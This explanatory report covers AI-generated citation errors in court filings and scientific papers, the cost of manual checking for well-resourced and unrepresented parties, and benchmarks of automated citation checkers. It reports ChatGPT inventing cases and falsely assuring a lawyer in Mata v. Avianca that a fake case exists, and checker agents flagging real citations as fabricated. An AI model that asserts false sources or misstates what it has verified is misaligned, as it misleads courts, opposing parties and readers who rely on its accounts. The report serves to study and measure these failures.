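# Catching errors in AI-written work when one side cannot afford to check it

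## Errors in AI-written work and who is left to catch them

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can draft a legal brief, a research paper or a consultant's report in minutes. Some of these drafts cite court cases or papers that do not exist, or describe real ones inaccurately. Such errors are usually called hallucinations. The person who submits the text ought to check it first. If they don't, the job falls to someone else, such as the other side in a lawsuit, a judge, a journal's reviewer, an auditor or the user of another AI model. Courts have the fullest record of these errors because the opposing side has a reason to look for them and the judge may write down what happened.

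### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known case comes from New York. In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the suit because Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on claims against airlines. On March 1, 2023, Mata's lawyers replied with a filing that cited and quoted several earlier decisions that supported his position.

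Judge Castel later explained in *Mata v. Avianca* where those decisions came from. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the filing, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. So he asked ChatGPT for an argument, then for case law, then for more cases, and it made the cases up. His colleague Peter LoDuca read the filing for style and signed it without opening any of the cases.

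In their reply of March 15, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. The court ran its own search, failed to find several of them too, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine. His April 25 filing included excerpts that ChatGPT had also generated. One was an opinion called "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", supposedly from a federal appeals court in Atlanta. That court's clerk confirmed that it had never issued the opinion. The text begins as a claim over a man's death and turns into a claim over an overbooked flight. Schwartz had at some point asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case, and the answer was that it "does indeed exist". He did not tell the court about ChatGPT until May 25.

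In June 2023 Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found bad faith, and gave much weight to how the lawyers had behaved after Avianca's warning. He also dismissed Mata's suit, according to Above the Law's *ChatGPT Lawyers Get Slap On The Wrist From Court* (2023). The $5,000 went to the court, and Avianca had not asked for its legal fees, so Avianca paid for the work of catching the error.

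### Who can check, and what a missed error costs them

The producer is the person or organisation that submits AI-written work, whether or not they checked it. In Mata's case that means Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies under Rule 11 that they made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it, so the producer has the duty to check. The incentive to check is weaker, because an error that nobody notices does the producer little harm and may even win the point. It can still hurt the client, who, as Castel observed, may lose the chance to argue from genuine precedents.

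The opposing party has the strongest reason to look for an error, because it loses if others believe the error. Avianca, for example, would have had to defend a lawsuit that the treaty barred. The opposing party also has to spend its own time and money on the search.

A third-party checker is anyone other than the producer who searches for errors, such as the opposing party or the court. In a Delaware case covered in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the court itself discovered the false authorities. A judge who misses a false authority may base a ruling on law that does not exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who keeps a public database of such decisions, lists a California appeal of May 2026, *H. C. v. Contreras*, in which both a lawyer and a judge appear to have relied on AI output. The appeal court reversed the judgment.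 False cases can also spread by accident. The lawyers whom Schwartz's firm hired for the sanctions hearing included three of the fake decisions in their own brief's table of authorities, and caught the mistake themselves.

Outside court, checkers have less at stake, and other people bear the losses from the errors they miss. A reviewer who overlooks an invented reference suffers very little, while later readers are left with the error. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 non-existent references in scientific papers for 2025 alone. With a commissioned report, the client bears the risk, though Willison (2025) noted one case in which the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of the price of a $440,000 report after admitting that it had used generative AI.

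### Five types of citation error

A US case citation, such as *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), contains several facts. The case name comes first, followed by the place of publication, here volume 997 of a series called the Federal Reporter, starting at page 762. The number 767 is the pincite, the exact page the writer relies on. The court and the year come last. Any of these can be wrong, and so can what the writer says about the case.

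In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted the errors they found in court filings into five types. The plainest is the non-existent, or fabricated, citation. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a Nevada case, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a decision that does not exist. Another is the mismatched case name, where the name and the publication details belong to different cases. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a lawyer gave the name *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a database number that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*.

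A wrong pincite cites the right case but the wrong page. People made this mistake long before chatbots. An appeal brief in *Gametek v. Zynga*, filed before 2022, cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision instead of page 68. A misquotation puts words in quotation marks that the source does not contain. The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive* attributed a sentence about courts' "inherent power to police themselves" to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision, but the decision does not contain that sentence.

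The last type is the misrepresented source, a real source cited for a claim it does not contain. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a defence lawyer wrote that a Pennsylvania court had required plaintiffs to show the precise content of a defamatory statement, but the court had not discussed the question.

A careless correction can turn one of these errors into another. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who learned that the quotations in his brief did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left in the false account of the cases. In November 2026 the court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500.

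One document can contain several types of error. The fake Varghese opinion cited other cases that do not exist. It also cited real cases, correctly named and numbered, for points about bankruptcy that they never discuss, and it attributed a passage to a real Supreme Court decision that does not contain it. Looking up the real cases in a legal database would only have confirmed that they exist. A lookup is enough to expose the first two types of error, but somebody has to open the source and read it to find the other three.

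Recall and precision measure how well a check works. Recall is the share of errors that the check finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that point to real errors. Suppose a brief has twenty citations, four of them false, and a checker flags five, of which three are false. Recall is three out of four, or 75%, and precision is three out of five, or 60%. The other two warnings are false alarms, because those citations are correct. Either number means little alone. A checker who flags all twenty citations reaches 100% recall but also raises sixteen false alarms, each of which somebody has to look into.

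### Why checking has become the scarce step

Chatbots have made drafting easy, but they have done much less to reduce the work of opening and reading sources. Liu and colleagues, who mainly set out to test automated checkers, ran an experiment on whether the problem fades as models improve.

The researchers collected filings that courts had flagged for AI errors and reconstructed prompts that could have produced them. They then gave the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each model had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so it was the one a self-represented litigant (someone without a lawyer) would most likely have used. The models generated more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked up every one in CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions, and Westlaw, a subscription service. They counted a citation as false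 if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the publication details. They did not count misquotations, misrepresented sources or wrong pincites (references to a specific page of an opinion), so the true error rates must be higher.

The false-citation rate was around 25% for GPT-3.5, fell to 1.23% for the early versions of GPT-4o in mid-2024, and rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is statistically significant (p = 0.001).

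Small error rates add up over a document. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one false citation at the 2024 rate, and about 49% at the GPT-5.1 rate. Newer models also include more citations in each document and cite more obscure cases. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 citations in other documents. For GPT-4o, the median dropped as low as 105. An obscure case may well suit the argument better, but it is harder to verify, partly because free databases are more likely to lack it.

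Liu and colleagues expect a growing volume of filings to make the problem worse. They draw on Cheng-chi Chang's comparison of legal drafting to coal in the nineteenth century, when more efficient engines made coal cheaper to use and people burned more of it. If cheaper drafting brings more filings, the amount of checking needed can grow even while the error rate falls. The experiment does not test this forecast, but lawyers who filed false citations have already told courts that they had no time to check.

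The newest model in the experiment dates from late 2025, so the experiment doesn't show how often models from late 2026 invent cases. The closest more recent evidence is indirect, and it suggests the opposite of what the experiment found.

### Counting the errors that courts write about

Charlotin began his database in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on AI hallucinations in law. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. The quarterly numbers fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline to better models and tools, and does not think hallucinations are a major problem.

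He may be right about the models, but the latest quarters are probably undercounted. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, recorded 2,184 cases in the database's October 10 update. By November 23 the database had grown by 150 cases, but Charlotin had logged only 117 for the entire fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must be decisions from earlier quarters that reached him late. More will presumably follow. The count could also fall because errors are shifting from invented cases, which a search exposes, to subtler ones that fewer people notice.

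Most of the people in the database had no lawyer. Vaquill downloaded the entries on October 12 and counted 1,492 from the United States, of which 885 (59%) involved self-represented litigants and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) has a higher share of people representing themselves, at 64% of its hundred entries, while 18% concern lawyers and the rest are mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, includes suspected and disputed cases and warns that the shares do not show which group makes more errors.

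The same warning applies to Charlotin's numbers, because his database contains only errors that somebody caught and a court then wrote about. He says the full set of fake citations is "necessarily wider". The court has to discuss the error in more than a passing reference and find or imply that a party relied on it, though he makes some exceptions for unconfirmed allegations. He or one of his contacts then has to come across the decision. Nobody knows how many errors the database misses.

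Errors are probably not caught equally often on both sides. A self-represented litigant who cites an invented case against a company will often face a lawyer with a Westlaw subscription, who can find the error in minutes. When a lawyer cites one against a person who has no lawyer and no legal database, the judge or a law clerk may be the only one able to notice. Some of the gap between 885 and 587 could therefore reflect who was able to check, but we can't tell how much from the database.

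## How a citation is checked by hand, and what each step costs

A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can usually find out within a minute whether a case exists, but checking whether it supports the claim in the brief takes much longer. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces an error from a real filing that a lookup would not have revealed. The filing cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, 217 F.R.D. 309, 322 (S.D.N.Y. 2003), as the source of the sentence "The duty to supervise is nondelegable." The case is real and the reference is correct, but the sentence is not in the opinion. Checking this citation by hand takes six steps, and the checker would find the error only at the fifth.

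### From the reference to the claim

The checker starts by typing the reference, 217 F.R.D. 309, into a database. (F.R.D. stands for Federal Rules Decisions, a series of federal rulings.) If nothing comes up, the case may be fabricated. The search only requires copying the number, and CourtListener offers it free. CourtListener's lookup service draws on nearly ten million citations, according to *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API* (Lissner, 2024).

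The checker then compares the name, court and year in the brief with the search result. This takes seconds and exposes mismatched case names.

Timings for this work are scarce and old. *An Evaluation of the Application of a Computerized Citation-Checking System* (Sager, 1977), written for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, estimates that a lookup took about two and a half minutes in printed volumes and half a minute on an early computer terminal. These estimates are rough, and the first conflicts with Sager's statement that a researcher checked more than 1,442 citations by hand in ten hours and 45 minutes, which would be less than half a minute each. The lookups included checking each case's later history, such as whether a higher court had reversed it, but did not include reading the opinion. Of 1,442 citations that court staff ran through the terminal,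 eight relied on cases that were no longer good law.

Next the checker opens the opinion. The last three steps depend on this one, though it doesn't expose an error by itself. It takes no skill and less than a minute if the checker has access to a copy.

With the opinion open, the checker turns to page 322. If the passage is on a different page, the pincite is wrong. This is quick when the copy marks where each page of the printed volume begins, but many free copies don't. Liu and colleagues gave AI checkers access to CourtListener, and 19.9% of the opinions the checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Without page numbers, a person has to search the whole opinion for the passage and still can't tell whether the brief cites the right page.

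To check a quotation, the checker searches the opinion for the exact words. The Zubulake citation fails this step. The search takes under a minute, but if it finds nothing, the checker has to look again, because a harmless misquotation gives the same result as an invented sentence. For example, a brief in *Loveridge v. Hall*, filed before chatbots were common, quoted a court as writing "jurisdiction over all" where the opinion has "jurisdiction of all".

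Finally, the checker reads the passage and decides whether it supports the claim. This step can reveal misrepresented sources, and it can take a few minutes, or an hour if the argument runs through the whole opinion. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a brief that cites an opinion to show that appeal judges should review a question for abuse of discretion, which means deferring to the trial judge. The opinion actually applies de novo review, which means deciding the question afresh. A reader who doesn't know the two terms could read the right page and still miss the error.

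An Oregon appeal court wrote in April 2026 that cite-checking "is not the type of work that requires a law degree" (quoted in Berman, *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient*). That seems right for the first five steps, but even trained people sometimes disagree on the last one. Verma had three legal analysts with litigation experience judge whether citations supported the claims attached to them. All three gave the same answer on nine of ten citations from court opinions and eight of ten from briefs. These samples are tiny, and Verma had deliberately corrupted some of the citations. Liu and colleagues got closer agreement when a second expert reviewed 40 of their labels for misrepresented sources and accepted 95% of them.

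### Why a fabricated citation can take longer to check

A checker can stop searching as soon as they find the cited case, but if the case is fabricated, they will never find it and must decide when to give up. A search can also miss a real case. The brief may contain a typing error, as in *Abbey v. United States*, where lawyers gave a volume number as 216 instead of 276, or the database may lack the case. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and 2,854 of them, about one in ten, were missing from CourtListener. Almost all of these were presumably real, since the briefs were filed before ChatGPT existed.

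A careful checker searches for the names of the parties, tries a second database, and then looks for the docket, the court's list of the documents filed in a case. Barago considers absence from Westlaw or Lexis (its main competitor) a good sign that a case doesn't exist, but still recommends checking the docket. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the clerk of the appeals court had to confirm that the Varghese opinion was fake.

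Searching by name can produce a hit even when the case is invented. When a judge sanctions somebody for inventing a case, the judge's opinion usually names that case, and the opinion goes into the databases. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, Westlaw adds a warning to such opinions within a day or two, but the checker has to open the result to see the warning.

Checking a citation by hand doesn't always settle whether the case exists. Liu and colleagues could not find a few of the citations in the older briefs, even on Westlaw, but still weren't confident that the cases did not exist. One was to "Ellis v. State", supposedly decided in Georgia in 1987.

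Judges have complained about the time this work takes. In the California appeal *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the court wrote that it had to "spend excessive time" on a simple case to track down fabricated authority, according to LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). *Over $24K in Sanctions for Alleged AI Hallucinations in Case Against FIFA* (2025), on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes another judge, who found at least 55 defective citations in one side's motions and needed hours to check them. The lawyers in that case denied using generative AI.

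Some fakes take less work to catch. If an invented case has another case's reference, the checker will see the mismatch on the first lookup and then only has to find out whether the named case exists under a different reference.

### What access costs in the United States

US court opinions are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. CourtListener, one of the free services, doesn't show whether a case is still good law. Lawyers mostly rely on Westlaw and Lexis, which do.

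The cheapest version of Westlaw starts at $107.25 a month, according to Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Legal Research*. The more advanced Westlaw Advantage costs $256.75 a month for a single federal circuit (a regional group of courts) and $399.75 for all state and federal courts, with discounts of 12% for a two-year contract and 18% for three years. These online prices are for law firms with up to ten lawyers, not the general public, according to Thomson Reuters' *Frequently Asked Questions*. Subscribers also get tools that speed up checking. A federal appeals court remarked in March 2026 that lawyers can now submit an entire brief to Westlaw or Lexis to check its citations and quotations.

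Liu and colleagues write that commercial databases routinely bill up to $100 a query. LexisNexis' *Law Firm Per Search Pricing* (2023) lists a similar access charge of $99, plus $2 to open a case and an administration charge of $200 a month. On an older version of the service, retrieving a case by its citation costs $24. These are list prices before discounts, and a firm with a flat-rate subscription pays them only for material outside its plan. Firms may also pass research costs on to clients. Campbell Law Observer's *The Expense of Online Law Databases* reports that Westlaw recommends charging the client $99 for each search and for each document the lawyer opens.

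PACER, the federal courts' online system for dockets and filings, charges 10 cents a page, up to $3 for most documents. Anyone without a case number has to search by name, and the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Wisconsin warns in its guidance that the limit does not apply to those searches. But the courts waive fees for anyone who runs up $30 or less in a quarter, and 75% of users pay nothing. On January 1, 2027, the price will rise to 12 cents a page and the waiver threshold to $40, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington's *Temporary Fee Increase Effective Jan. 1, 2027* (2026). Judges' opinions are free on PACER, and anyone can view case records at a courthouse without charge, according to the Omaha Daily Record's *Judiciary Doubles Waiver For Access to Court Records*.

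PACER doesn't cover state courts, which hear most disputes between landlords and tenants. State court records can cost far more than PACER's when bought through a commercial service. LexisNexis lists $21 for a document from the Los Angeles Superior Court and $61 for one from Delaware's Court of Chancery.

Unpublished opinions are even harder to check. Many rulings never appear in the printed volumes, so lawyers cite them by their number in a commercial database. For example, 2019 WL 1396975 is document 1396975 in Westlaw's collection for 2019. Anyone can look for a federal ruling on PACER if the brief also gives the docket number. Without it, a person who doesn't have Westlaw has little more than the parties' names to search with. Most of the 2,854 citations missing from CourtListener were Westlaw or Lexis numbers.

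The page numbers are missing for a similar reason. The official ones come from commercial publishers' formatting, so free collections often have the text of an opinion without them.

Some public law libraries offer a way around the paywall. Visitors to the Supreme Court of Ohio's law library can ask staff for access to a public Westlaw subscription, according to the court's *Online Databases*. The Franklin County Law Library, also in Ohio, has free computers and research materials, but its staff cannot give legal advice, according to its *About Us*.

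### A brief with 30 citations

Suppose a landlord's lawyer files a brief in an eviction case that cites 30 different cases, each with a pincite. That number is fairly ordinary, since TypeLaw, which formats legal briefs, counted an average of 33 sources per brief, 25 of them cases. The tenant can hire a small firm with a nationwide Westlaw subscription to check the brief, or check it alone on a phone.

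Assume that 27 of the cases are in CourtListener, since Liu and colleagues found one in ten missing. Of the other three, one is fabricated and two are real but unpublished state rulings, which the brief cites only by Westlaw number and no free website has. Assume also that five of the 27 free copies have no page numbers, close to the 19.9% above. The firm's half-minute lookup time comes from Sager. All the other times are guesses that allow for the tenant's small screen and lack of legal training. The firm's lawyer costs $300 an hour, and the tenant gives up $20 an hour in pay.

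| Task | Firm | Tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the reference and match the name | 30 × 0.5 min = 15 min | 30 × 2 min = 1 h |
| Open the opinion, find the page, compare any quotation | 29 × 2 min = 58 min | 22 × 4 min = 1 h 28 min |
| Judge whether the passage supports the claim | 29 × 8 min = 3 h 52 min | 22 × 20 min = 7 h 20 min |
| Search and read opinions without page numbers | not needed | 5 × 30 min = 2 h 30 min |
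| Keep looking for missing cases | 1 × 20 min = 20 min | 3 × 40 min = 2 h |
| **Total time** | **5 h 25 min** | **14 h 18 min** |
| Value of that time | $1,625 | $286 |
| Database fees | $399.75 for the month, shared with other work | $0 |

The firm spends about 70% of its time judging whether the sources support the claims, so the total depends heavily on the guess that this takes eight minutes per citation. At 15 minutes, the bill would rise to $2,640. To catch only invented cases and mismatched names, the firm could stop after 35 minutes, for $175. The same limited search would take the tenant three hours and leave three citations unresolved.

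Actual bills can be much higher, because lawyers also have to write up the errors and argue about them. Barago reports that the court in the Oregon case, *Williams v. Honl*, awarded just over $8,000 for responding to the faulty brief and to the court's order about it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) covered an Alabama case in which a judge ordered a lawyer to pay $55,597 for the time defence lawyers had spent on his misstatements of law.

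The tenant pays less than the firm's client would, but gets a worse check. After 14 hours, the tenant still cannot find three of the cited opinions or tell which one is fake. More hours on the phone would not help. Without the two unpublished rulings, the tenant cannot find the cited page, compare a quotation or judge the claim. The tenant also has not confirmed the page numbers for the five opinions without pagination. The tenant did check 22 citations in full, but may have misjudged some of them, for example by not knowing what de novo review is.

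The tenant could pay for access if LexisNexis would accept them as a customer. At Lexis's list prices, three searches, two opened cases and the monthly charge would come to $501, assuming every search triggers the access charge. That is more than a small firm pays for a month of nationwide Westlaw. If there is a law library nearby with a public Westlaw terminal, and it is open when the tenant is free, the tenant could open both rulings there for the cost of the trip.

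## Automated citation checkers: what they catch and what they miss

Software can do most of the searching that would take the tenant three hours, and some programs also read the sources. The programs vary widely in how many errors they find, and they flag some correct citations.

### From a PDF to a list of warnings

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes CiteVerifier, one of many citation checkers for scientific papers. CiteVerifier uses a program called GROBID to find the reference list in a paper's PDF and split each entry into authors, title, year and place of publication. It then looks for the title in its own store of earlier results, in DBLP (an index of computer science papers) and in Google Scholar. If it finds nothing, it searches the open web. If that fails too, a language model rereads the raw text of the reference, in case GROBID split it wrongly, and the search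 starts over.

Titles rarely match letter for letter, because PDFs break words at the ends of lines and authors make typing errors. CiteVerifier therefore counts how many single-character changes would turn one title into the other, and converts the count into a similarity between 0 and 1. It accepts a reference if the best match scores above 0.9, which allows five changes in a 60-character title. In real papers, 0.4% of references scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of chatbot-generated references. The program compares only titles, so a reference with a real title and invented authors passes.

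A person has to check the references that the software cannot match. Xu and colleagues ran CiteVerifier on 56,381 papers from eight computer science conferences, which contained about 2.2 million references. It flagged 2,530 of them, and 16 research assistants spent about a month searching for these by hand. Of the flagged references, 1,301 were real works and another 490 were websites, code and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739, or 29% of those flagged, were invalid. Of these, 603 were untraceable and 136 were real works with wrong details.

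The number of errors CiteVerifier missed is harder to estimate. The researchers checked 400 of the references it had accepted and found no errors, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, or some 16,000 references in a collection of this size.

For US court filings, the first lookup is simpler because a reference such as 217 F.R.D. 309 either leads to a case or doesn't. CourtListener's lookup service automatically extracts these references from a text, but not the pincites. The later steps still require something that can read the opinion.

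### How an AI agent checks a brief

A language model can read an opinion, but it is poor at judging whether a reference is valid. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models, most of them from 2025, a set of 100 references, half of them genuine, and asked which were valid. Even with web search, the models got an average of 38 right, fewer than the 50 expected from guessing. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, did best with 56. It caught all 50 false references but also rejected 44 of the 50 genuine ones.

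Liu and colleagues instead built an agent, a system in which the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. The agent can look up a citation or search by keyword in CourtListener, search the web, open an opinion, search inside it, read selected lines, take notes, or stop to reason. After every action, it updates a written record that marks each citation, quotation and claim in the text as correct, hallucinated or pending. The researchers had also tried a design without this record, but it lost track of its decisions in long runs.

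One of the briefs cited *Walters v. Benedict College* by its Westlaw number, 2006 WL 644442. CourtListener had no match, so the agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, marked the citation as pending and searched the web. It found a federal court document that cites the same case under the same number, but Google Scholar had no match. The agent finally recorded the citation as correct and noted that Google Scholar may well lack an unpublished ruling.

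In another run, the agent confirmed two quotations from a Supreme Court decision, *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, but CourtListener's copy had no page numbers. The agent searched the web for a paginated copy, could not fully verify the pincite (the cited page), and left it pending instead of marking it wrong.

### Results on the LePhantomCite benchmark

To measure how well such agents work, Liu and colleagues built a test set called LePhantomCite. It has 1,300 short excerpts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain an error. A thousand of the excerpts come from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and Liu's team planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are statements of what a real case decided, written by language models for a 2024 study by Matthew Dahl and colleagues. Liu's team checked all 300 against Westlaw and found only 42 correct. Errors are therefore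 far more common in the test set than in ordinary briefs.

The researchers tested the checkers on 390 of the excerpts and allowed 30 steps for each. With GPT-5, the agent found 84.4% of the errors, and 40.8% of its warnings were right. Without the agent's tools, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors, and 36.9% of its warnings were right. Claude Code, a ready-made agent from Anthropic, was tested with Opus 4.8 and found 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its warnings were right. These figures imply that GPT-5 raised about one false alarm per excerpt and Claude Code about one for every six excerpts.

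The table shows recall for each type of error, and includes Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ran in the same agent as GPT-5.

| Type of error | Number in the benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | 158 | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Mismatched case name | 189 | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Wrong pincite | 177 | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
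| Misquotation | 167 | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented source | 416 | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| **Recall, all types** | 1,107 | 84.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
| **Precision** | | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% |

Wrong pincites account for about half of GPT-5's misses, largely because free copies of opinions often lack page numbers. An earlier blog post by the same researchers, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, reports that GPT-5's recall was only 18.2% on pincites and 82.8% overall. Those figures come from an older draft, and the table's figures replace them.

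The perfect scores for fabricated citations probably overstate how well the checkers work in practice. The researchers made these citations by combining random numbers with the names of law reports that don't exist, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". A chatbot can also invent a case in a real series, and then an empty search result might only mean that the database is incomplete. The misquotations, however, are harder to spot than many real ones. The researchers replaced one or two words with synonyms, for example changing "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions". A wholly invented sentence, like the one attributed to the Zubulake opinion, should be easier to catch.

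GPT-5 also ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, where it reached the limit of 30. It used 15.3 steps on average, although half of the excerpts contain no more than two citations. The limit caused 36.7% of its misses by ending the run before it had finished checking. Another 30.6% came from unreliable behaviour, such as stopping early or returning the answer in the wrong format. A higher limit would probably help, but the agent also wasted steps by looking up the same citation more than once in 39.7% of its runs. Whole briefs will be harder for it, since the longest one the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations.

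The agent did find more than ten mistakes made by the lawyers who wrote the original briefs, mostly misspelled names and wrong numbers. The researchers had to correct their answer key to count them. All the models in the table now have successors, which may well do better, but they still can't read an opinion they have no access to.

### When a missing record looks like a fake

The test excerpts contain 132 different correct citations that CourtListener's lookup cannot find. The researchers left all of them unaltered, so every warning about one is a false alarm. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. The weaker models seem to have treated absence from one free database as proof that a case was invented. GPT-5 more often kept looking, and it confirmed 40 of the citations from other sources and left 33 pending.

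A checker with a Westlaw or Lexis subscription could have settled many of them quickly. Software can't always use databases that are free for people. CanLII, Canada's free database, has most of the country's court decisions, but it did not let AI agents use it when Liu and colleagues wrote their blog post.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested citation checkers on a benchmark of 2,526 scientific references, some genuine and some with errors in the title, authors or other details. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 12.7% of the correct references when it judged them from memory, and 43.1% when it could also call a lookup tool. Agents in this test tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing, although every database lacks some real papers.

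The researchers got far fewer false alarms by first having a rule-based program sort the references into verified, false and uncertain, then having the model investigate only the uncertain ones. With Sonnet 4.6, this combination caught 99.0% of the errors and flagged 3.7% of the correct references. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they regard these numbers as an upper limit on performance.

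Some studies use methods that can misclassify real papers as fabricated. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compares each reference with three databases and counts it as hallucinated unless it scores at least 80 in one of them. A real paper missing from all three would therefore count as hallucinated.

### The withdrawn 17% estimate

In January 2026 the information systems researcher H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models pointed to works that could not be found. After a reader asked how this figure fitted with others in the paper, İlter rechecked the data and withdrew the estimate in November. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) traces the estimate mostly to errors in the checking program.

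The program read the references from PDFs, and many included a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication. Where the PDF conversion had dropped the space after a DOI, the program treated the following text as part of the identifier, so the lookup failed and the program recorded a hallucination. Of 154 supposedly broken identifiers, 116 had extra text attached in this way and 33 were cut short.

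The program labelled 939 citations as phantoms. İlter matched 652 of them to real works. Another 208 corresponded to no reference and were probably scraps of tables and captions. None of the 939 turned out to be fabricated. The program also failed to extract any references from 16 of the 50 papers.

For the second attempt, İlter took the references from the files used to typeset the papers. The new program looked up each DOI and each identifier from the preprint server arXiv, compared the registered title with the cited one, and then searched two large indexes, Crossref and OpenAlex. It recorded "not found" only if every search had worked, and "not checked" if any had failed. İlter then reviewed the 326 doubtful references with help from Anthropic's Claude and judged 13 to be fabricated, or 0.14% of all 9,012. No second person checked these verdicts, and most of them rest on records the program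 had already found. The exact number is therefore uncertain, though it would take a great many mistakes to bring the rate back to 17%.

Even the improved program marked only five of the 13 fabricated references as not found or as having another work's identifier. It filed the other eight as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real papers. One reference gave the correct arXiv identifier for a paper called *Self-Refine*, but invented the authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Looking up that identifier leads to a real paper, which makes the reference seem sound.

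### Five reference checkers on the same 104 references

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had found problems in 33 of the references by hand, including wrong authors, faulty DOIs and works they could not trace. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Tool | Problems found (of 33) | Correct references flagged (of 71) | Recall | Precision |
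|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problem, but it flagged half of the correct references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the problems. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to faulty extraction from PDFs, incomplete databases and limits on automated searches, among other causes. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problems come from a single document, so the ranking could easily change with other papers.

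*Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a checker on the website AtomGPT flagged 94 of 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The test included no genuine citations, so it did not measure how often the checker wrongly flags those.

### Ten false citations in a thousand

Precision also depends on how common errors are. Nearly a third of the references in Badalova and Mayr's test had a problem, far more than most documents would have.

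Suppose a set of filings contains 1,000 citations and ten of them are false. A checker with 84% recall, about the same as GPT-5's, finds about eight of the ten. If it also flags 5% of the 990 correct citations, it raises about 50 false alarms. Only eight of its roughly 58 warnings (14%) are then right, and it misses two false citations. If 100 of the 1,000 citations were false, the same checker would give 84 true warnings and 45 false ones.

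The assumed false-alarm rate of 5% is generous to the checkers. Kim and colleagues compared 13 checkers built by others, none of which used a search agent. Only two had a false-alarm rate of 5% or less, and both caught fewer than half of the errors. The researchers calculate that if 2% of references are false, the best checkers find one real error for every six to ten warnings, and the worst find fewer than one for every 35 warnings.

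The opposing party or the court then has to check all 58 warnings. If each warning takes as long as the search for a missing case in the landlord's brief, the small law firm would need 20 minutes per warning, or more than 19 hours and $5,800 in total. The tenant would need 40 minutes per warning, or almost 39 hours. These guesses may be low. If the 16 assistants who sorted CiteVerifier's warnings worked full time, they spent about an hour on each one, including repeat checks.

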